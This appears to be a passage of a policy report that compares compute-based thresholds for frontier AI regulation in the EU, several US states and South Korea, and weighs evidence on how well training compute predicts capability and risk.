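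New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. Large developers share the office's running costs. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, but the Act does not let it change the 10^26 figure. Accredited universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research.

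Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, with the same compute figure, revenue test and 72-hour deadline as New York's law. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it at least once a year (New York allows two years). Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers. As in New York, the state agency can recommend changes to the law but can't alter the threshold.

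The Illinois law takes effect in stages. The enacted text sets a date of January 2028 only for the frameworks and audits. The clause on transparency reports has no separate date, which suggests that it applies when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer's first reports may contain little about risk, because they have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later. Commentators disagree about the dates. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028 for both transparency reporting and audits.

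Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. None of the three states requires developers to include a model's training compute in the transparency report. New York's office could ask for the figure in the disclosure statement, because it decides what that document must contain, and Illinois gives its agency the same discretion. But unlike the AI Act, neither state's law requires a developer to report a model's training compute when it crosses the compute threshold.

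### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the duties tied to it apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and risks a broad and serious impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

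The Korean threshold is a cumulative total, though some English summaries, such as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, wrongly give it as operations "per second". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the government amended the decree on 20 July 2026, but the figure was still 10^26 a month later, when the software industry association BSA commented on a draft of more detailed rules.

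A company that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed no existing model met the conditions when the law took effect. The government can fine a company only if it has ignored an order to correct a violation, and fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000.

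As quoted in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the draft rules would count all training-related computation, such as data preprocessing and fine-tuning, except operations that did not substantially improve performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution.

BSA has a stronger objection to how the draft treats companies that modify existing systems. A company whose substantial modification brings a system within the law takes on all the safety duties, even for stages of training it had no part in, while the original developer, whose model was below the threshold, has none. BSA points out that the modifier usually can't see the original training data or test results, and wants its duties limited to risks from its own changes. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the problem would exist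 whoever raised it. The Commission's guidelines avoid part of this problem by limiting a modifier's documentation to the modification.

A presidential decree sets the figure, so the government can change it without going back to parliament. An expert group that the ministry convened in March 2026 is reviewing the Act, and BSA expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

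### Two federal thresholds that no longer apply

McDermott traces the states' choice of 10^26 to the revoked Biden order. The Commerce Department used the same figure in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule published in January 2025. Exporters would have needed a licence to send many countries the parameters of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold was set to rise as they improved. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the framework, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

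Congress could still set a new federal threshold. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would scale duties to the size of the developer, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### The thresholds compared

| | EU: general-purpose | EU: systemic risk | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
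|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Legal effect | Indicative sign | Rebuttable presumption | Definition | Definition | Definition | One of three required conditions |
| What counts | Compute that directly updates parameters | All compute that contributes to capabilities, including private synthetic data | Original training and later modifications | Same as California | Same as California | In the draft rules, all training-related compute that substantially improves performance |
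| Company-size test | None | None | More duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | None |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers | Similar to New York, plus annual audits for large developers | Risk management, incident response, reports to the ministry |
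| Who can change the number | Commission, in its guidelines | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | Government, by decree |
| In force | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 22 January 2026 |

### Four hypothetical models

The following examples assume that each company releases its model in both the EU and California.

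Suppose a small firm trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. On Clark's assumptions, the chips would cost about $31 million. In the EU, the firm has to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, because neither the presumption nor the duties depend on revenue. It can argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, but it has to comply while it waits for an answer. If its turnover is €20 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, because the higher of the two limits applies. SB 53 imposes no duties on the firm, because training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations.

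**A company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.** It has the same duties in the EU as the small firm, but its maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, is $60 million. In California it counts as a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework and transparency reports that summarize its risk assessments, report regularly on internal use, and give staff an anonymous channel to raise concerns. If its revenue were $400 million, it would only have to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents, keep its statements about risk truthful, and protect whistleblowers.

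A developer might build a highly capable model with 3 × 10^24 operations, perhaps by distilling a larger model. The EU would treat it as general-purpose, so the documentation and copyright duties would apply, but would not presume systemic risk. If the model matches the most advanced ones, it meets the test in Article 51 regardless of its compute, and the developer should notify the Commission. If the developer disagrees or says nothing, the Commission can designate the model using the criteria in Annex XIII, after which Article 55 applies. California has no equivalent power, so even conclusive proof that the model could cause a catastrophe would not make it a frontier model under SB 53.

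**A company uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations to modify another company's model, which took 3 × 10^25 to train.** The modification uses half as much compute as the original training, above the one-third threshold, so the Commission would normally treat the modifier as the provider of a new model. The combined total is 4.5 × 10^25, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the duties of Article 55. The original developer keeps its duties for the original model. If the original developer had made the change itself, the Commission would treat the work as a further stage in the same model's lifecycle.

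California's law does not apply to this modification, since 4.5 × 10^25 is below 10^26. It might not apply even if the combined total were above 10^26. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is enough to make the modified model a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. On a plain reading, neither company meets this definition, so nobody has a frontier developer's duties for the model.

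## Why compute is used as a sign of capability, and where the link fails

The case for regulating by compute rests on four claims:

1. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error.
2. Lower prediction error brings broader capability.
3. More capability brings more potential for large-scale harm.
4. A developer knows the compute before release and can't reduce it much without losing capability.

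Claims 1 to 3 link compute to danger, and each holds only on average. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with danger, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that the errors add up in this way and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Claim 4 is their main reason for using it anyway.

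### Compute and prediction error

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. When researchers train models of different sizes, they find that the loss falls along a smooth curve, and they call the formula for such a curve a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

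L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their data. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the training text gets longer.

Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, reducing either term of the loss formula takes more compute, with diminishing returns. If α and β were both 0.3, making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text would halve both terms but take a hundred times the compute.

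Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. For 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, they could find the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the test result. Larger training runs were clearly associated with lower error. Their formula, extended to allow for progress over time, accounted for about 91% of the variation in results they had not used to fit it. The formula also uses the date, so the 91% does not measure the effect of compute alone.

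Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that such curves should be called laws. Each data point is an expensive training run, so researchers often fit the curves to fewer than a hundred models, and some published results have not held up under slightly different assumptions. Extending a curve by several orders of magnitude also magnifies small errors. The 231 models partly address the concern about sample size, but they come from many laboratories and the results are noisy.

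Developers do rely on these curves, though. Meta planned its training run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B using experiments of at most 10^22 operations, nearly four thousand times smaller. This claim is the least seriously disputed of the four, at least for models built and trained as they are today.

### From prediction to capability

A model's loss, which measures how well it predicts the next word of a text, matters to a regulator only if a model that predicts better can also do more.

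Erben and colleagues point out that training compute for language models grew by eight orders of magnitude in a decade, while the models became much more useful. According to Hooker, most models before 2017 could handle only narrow linguistic tests. Current models can write working code. Data and training methods also improved over those years, so the history alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute. Erben and colleagues also cite research that used compute to predict a model's average score across many tasks, though they describe the correlation as weak.

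Hooker objects that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for the loss. Scores on particular tasks often follow irregular curves, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler concede this and add that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on a few of these, performance improved again with still larger models.

They also argue that some of the jumps come from how researchers measure ability. When a task counts as a success only if every step is right, small gains at each step can produce a large gain on the whole task. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%.

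This explains sudden jumps but doesn't make them much easier to forecast. An attacker needs the whole task to work, so the measure that jumps is the one that matters for safety. Heim and Koessler admit that finding a smooth measure that would give advance warning is itself hard.

Hooker also points out that small models keep beating large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

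These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws' thresholds are based on operations. Developers trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the simple formula, training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, or about a fifth as many. Compute still clearly failed as a proxy for capability, since Llama performed better, but the failure was much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

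### From capability to harm

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists ways people could misuse more capable models, including surveillance, cyberattacks and developing chemical and biological weapons. It also argues that such models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet seen in existing models.

But harm also depends on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of the people who want to misuse it, whether the same model helps defenders more than attackers, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope with an attack. Greater capability could also raise or lower the risk of accidents, because a better model has more influence but makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

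Hooker's counterexample is two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which gets safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although one is much less dangerous. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove much of the safety training. For closed models, it is a fair criticism of any rule that requires safeguards based on operations alone. It matters less for a rule that only requires developers to test their models, since testing is how they would find the difference.

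She also notes that toxic output and leaks of memorised personal data get worse as models grow, even when the models are far below any compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would deal with such harms through rules that apply regardless of compute, as the EU does with copyright.

Ideally, a law would refer to risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how other industries do this. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. There is no record of AI disasters comparable to aviation's, and estimates of their likelihood are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better guide to risk than compute, but they too recommend compute as the first filter.

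### Early knowledge and evasion

Heim and Koessler say that compute is hard to game, besides being known early. A company could train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping its abilities, but if it cuts the number of training operations, the model gets worse.

The link between compute and capability holds for a given design and training method. If the method improves, a developer can use fewer operations to train an equally capable model. Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress, not an attempt to avoid the law. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about cheating, but a regulator trying to catch dangerous models could still miss one that falls below the threshold, whatever the developer's motive.

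Developers can also deliberately stay below a training threshold while still getting frontier abilities. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model after training it, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Depending on the law, compute used for the first three may still count toward the threshold.

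### Where Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker

Hooker concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", while Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is the best first filter available. Yet they agree on most of the facts. Both accept that compute tracks risk imperfectly, that the relationship changes, and that regulators should update their thresholds and use other measures as well. Hooker also grants that operation counts allow comparisons across different hardware and that cloud companies might be able to infer the counts.

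One disagreement is about the purpose of a threshold. Hooker judges it as an estimate of a model's risk, and by that standard it does badly. Heim and Koessler want it only to determine which developers the regulator examines, and they complain that her essay ignores this function. If a model exceeds the threshold but turns out to be harmless, its developer has paid for some tests and can then drop the precautions.

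Their answer deals with false alarms but does little about Hooker's worry that a dangerous model may never reach the threshold. A regulator that uses compute as a first filter examines only the models above the threshold, so it won't catch dangerous ones below it. The EU can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but California has no such remedy.

Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly, if at all, which would leave time to adjust, while Hooker expects new designs to disrupt it quickly. She cites a precedent from the years after 2012, when a different kind of neural network invalidated earlier estimates of the compute needed to recognise images.

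The hardest disagreement to settle is over which measures besides compute could be used to filter models. Hooker proposes an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for particular risks, such as help with biological weapons. Heim and Koessler exclude capability tests from the first filter because nobody can run them before the model exists. Her index could pick out models for an audit more accurately, but regulators can't use it to tell a developer to protect the parameters from theft during training.

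So the choice depends partly on which failure a government fears most. Early notice is worth a good deal of inaccuracy if the concern is theft or the release of open weights, which nobody can recall. Hooker's approach is better for deciding which models already on the market deserve an audit.

Both sides have a stake in the debate. Hooker headed the research lab at Cohere, which builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Heim co-wrote both *The Role of Compute Thresholds* and the study by Erben and colleagues, so neither is independent support for his view.

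In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% and they knew of only one case, a small robotics model, above 14%. A year later, Heim and his new co-authors wanted to count later stages as well. They wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened, and that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. This shift supports Hooker's argument, at least about the pace of change.

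### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, through better designs, cleaner data and better training procedures. Ho and colleagues measured this by adding the calendar year to the scaling law, so that a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters and the amount of data by fixed factors. They define effective compute as the number of operations a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with the older methods.

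The researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 90% interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, which means a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the work, gave a 95% interval of only 5 to 14 months. People tend to quote the summary's figure, but the published estimate is much less certain.

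*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives two more estimates. Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in hardware prices out of the fall in the price of using open models and got about threefold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Their estimated rates of progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The central estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from onefold, which means no progress, to fiftyfold.

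Estimates of catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls, range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Catching up is plausibly faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's model.

The table shows what each rate would mean for an ability that first took 10^25 operations, if the rate held for two years.

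| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Operations needed two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Comparison across benchmarks | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Catch-up, low | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| Catch-up, high | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that once took enough compute to meet the EU's threshold and trigger the presumption would need about a ninth as much two years later, or a thirty-sixth if the yearly factor is six. On Clark's assumptions, the cost of renting the chips would fall from $6.9 million to about $770,000 at the slower rate and $190,000 at the faster one, even if chips got no cheaper.

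The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it implies that someone could reproduce a 10^25 model for about $2,000 of chip time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation even with their own slower rate. That rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023, but they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Some improvements work only in large models, and others stop helping as models grow. They found no compelling evidence that a very small model can match a much larger one just by using every modern technique.

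Efficiency gains undermine a fixed threshold more than they undermine ranking models by compute. The leading developers benefit from them too, and Erben and colleagues note that the industry has so far put the savings into larger training runs. Over the same nine years, training compute grew about a millionfold and accounted for slightly under two-thirds of total progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models with the most compute could therefore remain the most capable even as the compute needed for any particular ability fell. A threshold's figure should rise if it is meant to track the most capable models, and fall if it is meant to track a particular ability.

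### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The scaling law describes only pre-training. An operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a particular skill far more than one used for pre-training, but a legal threshold based on total compute counts both equally.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25.

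They don't think this ruins compute as a proxy for capability. Larger models also benefit, and some techniques work better on them, so the models' ranking should stay roughly the same. They expected that no model would overtake rivals pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. This is plausible when all developers apply the same techniques, but less so when one discovers a method before the others.

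Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability. A student model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but the Commission leaves that compute out of the student's total. A student with a small total may therefore still depend on a large amount of compute.

Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems. Researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, which raised its accuracy from 45% to 68% and took only about 2% of the original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Erben and colleagues add that such small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects.

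However, distillation requires a teacher model to copy from. If a new ability has to appear in a large model before anyone can copy it into a small one, a compute threshold can still give warning of it, but only for as long as the copying takes.

### Compute spent after training

A trained model can do better on a hard problem without adding to its training compute. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, try many times and keep the best result, search documents, or run software.

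The gain from repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of five hundred will succeed more than 99% of the time. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help. The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. An attacker can quickly check whether a piece of code breaks into a test computer, but checking whether a proposed laboratory procedure works may take weeks of laboratory work, so extra attempts are less useful for finding one.

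*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it, which would undermine the whole threshold approach. It adds that performance tends to level off, and that scientists and engineers take a long time to find methods that push past the plateau. A model of GPT-4's generation given 100,000 times more compute per task might be unable to use most of it. But the article also shows one case in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase.

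Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly may need only 10^24 in one that uses enough inference compute, though he offers this as an illustration, not a measurement. He concludes from this and similar effects that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. He is right if "determines" is taken literally, but few defenders of thresholds claim that compute determines capability in that sense. Ansari himself would keep thresholds as a first screen.

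Adding inference to the legal total would not be a simple fix, because the training total is the same for everyone who uses a model, whereas inference depends on what each user asks and how much they pay. The same model could be weak on a phone and very capable when a company runs it on a thousand chips. Rules on inference would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how a developer made it.

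### DeepSeek and GPT-5

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most of its tests. The EU presumption therefore covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

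Average progress in efficiency doesn't explain this. If efficiency improved threefold a year, five months would account for a factor of 1.6, and if it improved sixfold, a factor of 2.1. The two models differ by a factor of more than 11. Meta had chosen a conservative design that uses every parameter for every token. A yearly average describes the whole field, and some developers are far more efficient than others at any given time.

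For R1, DeepSeek added a lot of reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget, which implies a total of about 4.1 × 10^24. The total counted under the law might be higher if DeepSeek generated a lot of private synthetic data, but it would have to more than double to reach 10^25. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on mathematics and coding as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from a few months earlier.

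This is good evidence that a model can approach the frontier in some important skills without triggering the presumption. It is weaker evidence that R1 belonged in the EU's strictest class, since the Act's standard is the capabilities of the most advanced models, not only their mathematics. OpenAI has not published a compute total for o1, so it is also unclear whether R1 surpassed models that used much more compute, which Heim and Koessler had thought unlikely.

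OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5 (February 2025), but Epoch AI judges that it used less training compute. If so, it is an exception to the usual link between compute and capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the policy, argued that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

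The judgement rests on outside estimates, since OpenAI has disclosed neither figure. It fits the *Safety Report*'s finding that recent progress owes less to larger models. GPT-5 could still be above a legal threshold even if it used less compute than its predecessor. A threshold misses only models whose total compute falls below it, so a regulator can tolerate many errors in the ranking of the models above it. DeepSeek is therefore a more serious problem for thresholds than GPT-5.

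### Average performance and single dangerous skills

Even where compute predicts a model's overall performance, it may not predict whether the model can do a particular dangerous task. If a hundred skills each appeared abruptly, each at a different level of compute, the average score would rise almost smoothly, and nobody could tell from it which skill would appear next. Erben and colleagues conclude from the research they review that compute has some value for predicting performance across many tasks, but is not reliable for individual ones, where the choice of training technique may matter more.

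Some skills improve more predictably with compute than others. Hooker cites work in which coding ability improved fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities developed erratically. Forecasts about software, and perhaps about some kinds of cyberattack, may therefore be more accurate than forecasts about weapons. She recommends that governments say which risks worry them, so that researchers can study the relevant skills rather than general progress.

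How well compute suits each law depends on what the law covers. The EU's strictest class covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and compute is a reasonable first guess at that kind of overall ability. California's definition of catastrophic risk concerns specific acts, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. A model could acquire one of those skills with far fewer than 10^26 operations, especially if fine-tuned for it.

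The Biden order set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for biological models to address one such skill. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded this limit about sixfold, without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether thresholds make sense in biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a limit low enough to catch them would cover many developers. The quality of the data also matters much more to what these tools can do. A developer could also avoid the lower limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

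## Fixed and moving thresholds: how many models they catch

More models exceed a fixed threshold every year, because developers keep building larger clusters. The models just above it also become more capable, because training methods improve. Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold in response depends on what it is for.

### Why the aim decides the direction

A threshold meant to catch every model with a given ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software, has to fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 within two years.

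The AI Act defines its strictest class as the most advanced models of the day, and a threshold meant to catch only those models has to rise. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. That is more than 200 times the threshold needed to catch models of a constant ability, so no single number can serve both aims for long.

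A regulator may also want to cover only as many models as its staff can examine. This is another reason for a higher threshold, since lowering it brings in many older models along with the newly capable ones. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest using compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and relying on other rules once models trained with less compute have the same abilities. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, perhaps with a cut-off date to keep old models out.

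They also point out that an ability can become less dangerous over time. If defenders use AI to fix software flaws before attackers find them, a model that once needed close supervision may no longer need it. A regulator concerned with harm might then raise the threshold even though the ability is getting cheaper. But Erben and colleagues admit that how capability relates to systemic risk is poorly understood, which makes it hard to turn this argument into a number.

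### How many models to expect

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. It estimates how much compute the industry will have and divides it among models of different sizes.

They expected the compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates. The first, 3.4-fold, comes from a detailed forecast of chip supply and data-centre construction. The second, 6.3-fold, is the annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They gave the first estimate three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. They assumed developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses.

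The researchers assumed that training compute would be split among models of different sizes much as it had been in earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of that year's training compute, and models between ten and a hundred times smaller used most of the rest. They also assumed that the largest run would use roughly 5% to 50% of each year's training compute. Their program then drew random models from each size group until it had used up the group's compute, and counted those above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times, varying the uncertain assumptions.

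The table shows the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so they include any models that developers have since withdrawn.

| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
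| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

On these medians, 22 new models pass 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. In the table, about 25 models exceed 10^25 at the end of 2024, 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 10^27 at the end of 2028, so a threshold would have to rise tenfold every two years to keep covering the same number of models. The American states and South Korea use 10^26, so the number of models they cover grows in the same way but starts later.

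Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years, so 2024 is a better test. For that year, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of the year's largest model themselves.

Their medians are probably too low, since they come from Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out models that were neither influential, widely used nor expensive to train. This matters less near the frontier, where the database misses few models. They also didn't count models that other companies had modified. But they did count models that the AI Act doesn't cover because developers release them only outside the EU, for example in China.

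Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of models released each year. It projects about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls once companies have finished the clusters already under construction, and rises to 528 if investment booms until the largest cluster costs about a trillion dollars.

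The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, at 24 and 30 models above 10^26, but both extrapolate from the same database, so neither confirms the other. Erben and colleagues separately forecast the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide for planning the size of a regulatory office.

### What Epoch has counted

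Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 operations or more, and another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, and it omits GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the latter of which Epoch names elsewhere as the largest known training run. The true number in late 2026 is therefore almost certainly higher. The count of 33 is consistent, as a mid-2025 figure, with Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64 for the end of that year.

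Second-hand reports are less reliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* reports that Epoch's count rose from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Developers can't have released that many such models in that time, and Epoch had already counted 30 in April 2025, so the lower figure must be an error or a count of something else.

Even the count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI treats its most reliable compute figures as accurate within a factor of three and its speculative ones within a factor of 30. It gives figures for 25 of the 33 models, and 14 of those figures are no more than three times the threshold. For the other eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it infers only that they are probably above 10^25.

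The 33 models come from just 12 developers. Regulating them takes less work than if each came from a different company, because a company can use one safety framework for all its models and reuse earlier risk assessments that still apply. Each new model still needs some examination.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

A law could also cover every model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator would reset the threshold every three months. Any model trained in the following three months would face extra reporting duties if it used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model at the start of the period.

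Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold one order of magnitude below that would be 5 × 10^25, five times the AI Act's. By Epoch's estimates, it would cover a new model trained with as much compute as Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) or GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25), but not one trained with as much as Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25). If a company then trained a model with five times Grok 4's compute, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 and would no longer cover a new model that used as much compute as Claude Opus 4.

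The appeal of a moving threshold is a steadier workload for regulators. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that it would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. The forecast is steady largely because they divide compute between large and small models in much the same proportions every year, so extra compute makes the top models bigger but not more numerous. If many more companies could afford the largest runs, the count would rise. In Epoch's scenarios for 2030, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run varies from 3 to 56.

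The rule's main weakness is that the threshold depends on a number that the leading developer may not disclose. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is an estimate, and an error of up to a factor of three in either direction would put the threshold anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. If another company had trained a larger model without disclosing it, the threshold would be too low. A regulator could use confidential figures instead, but anyone could then multiply the published threshold by ten to learn how much compute the leader used.

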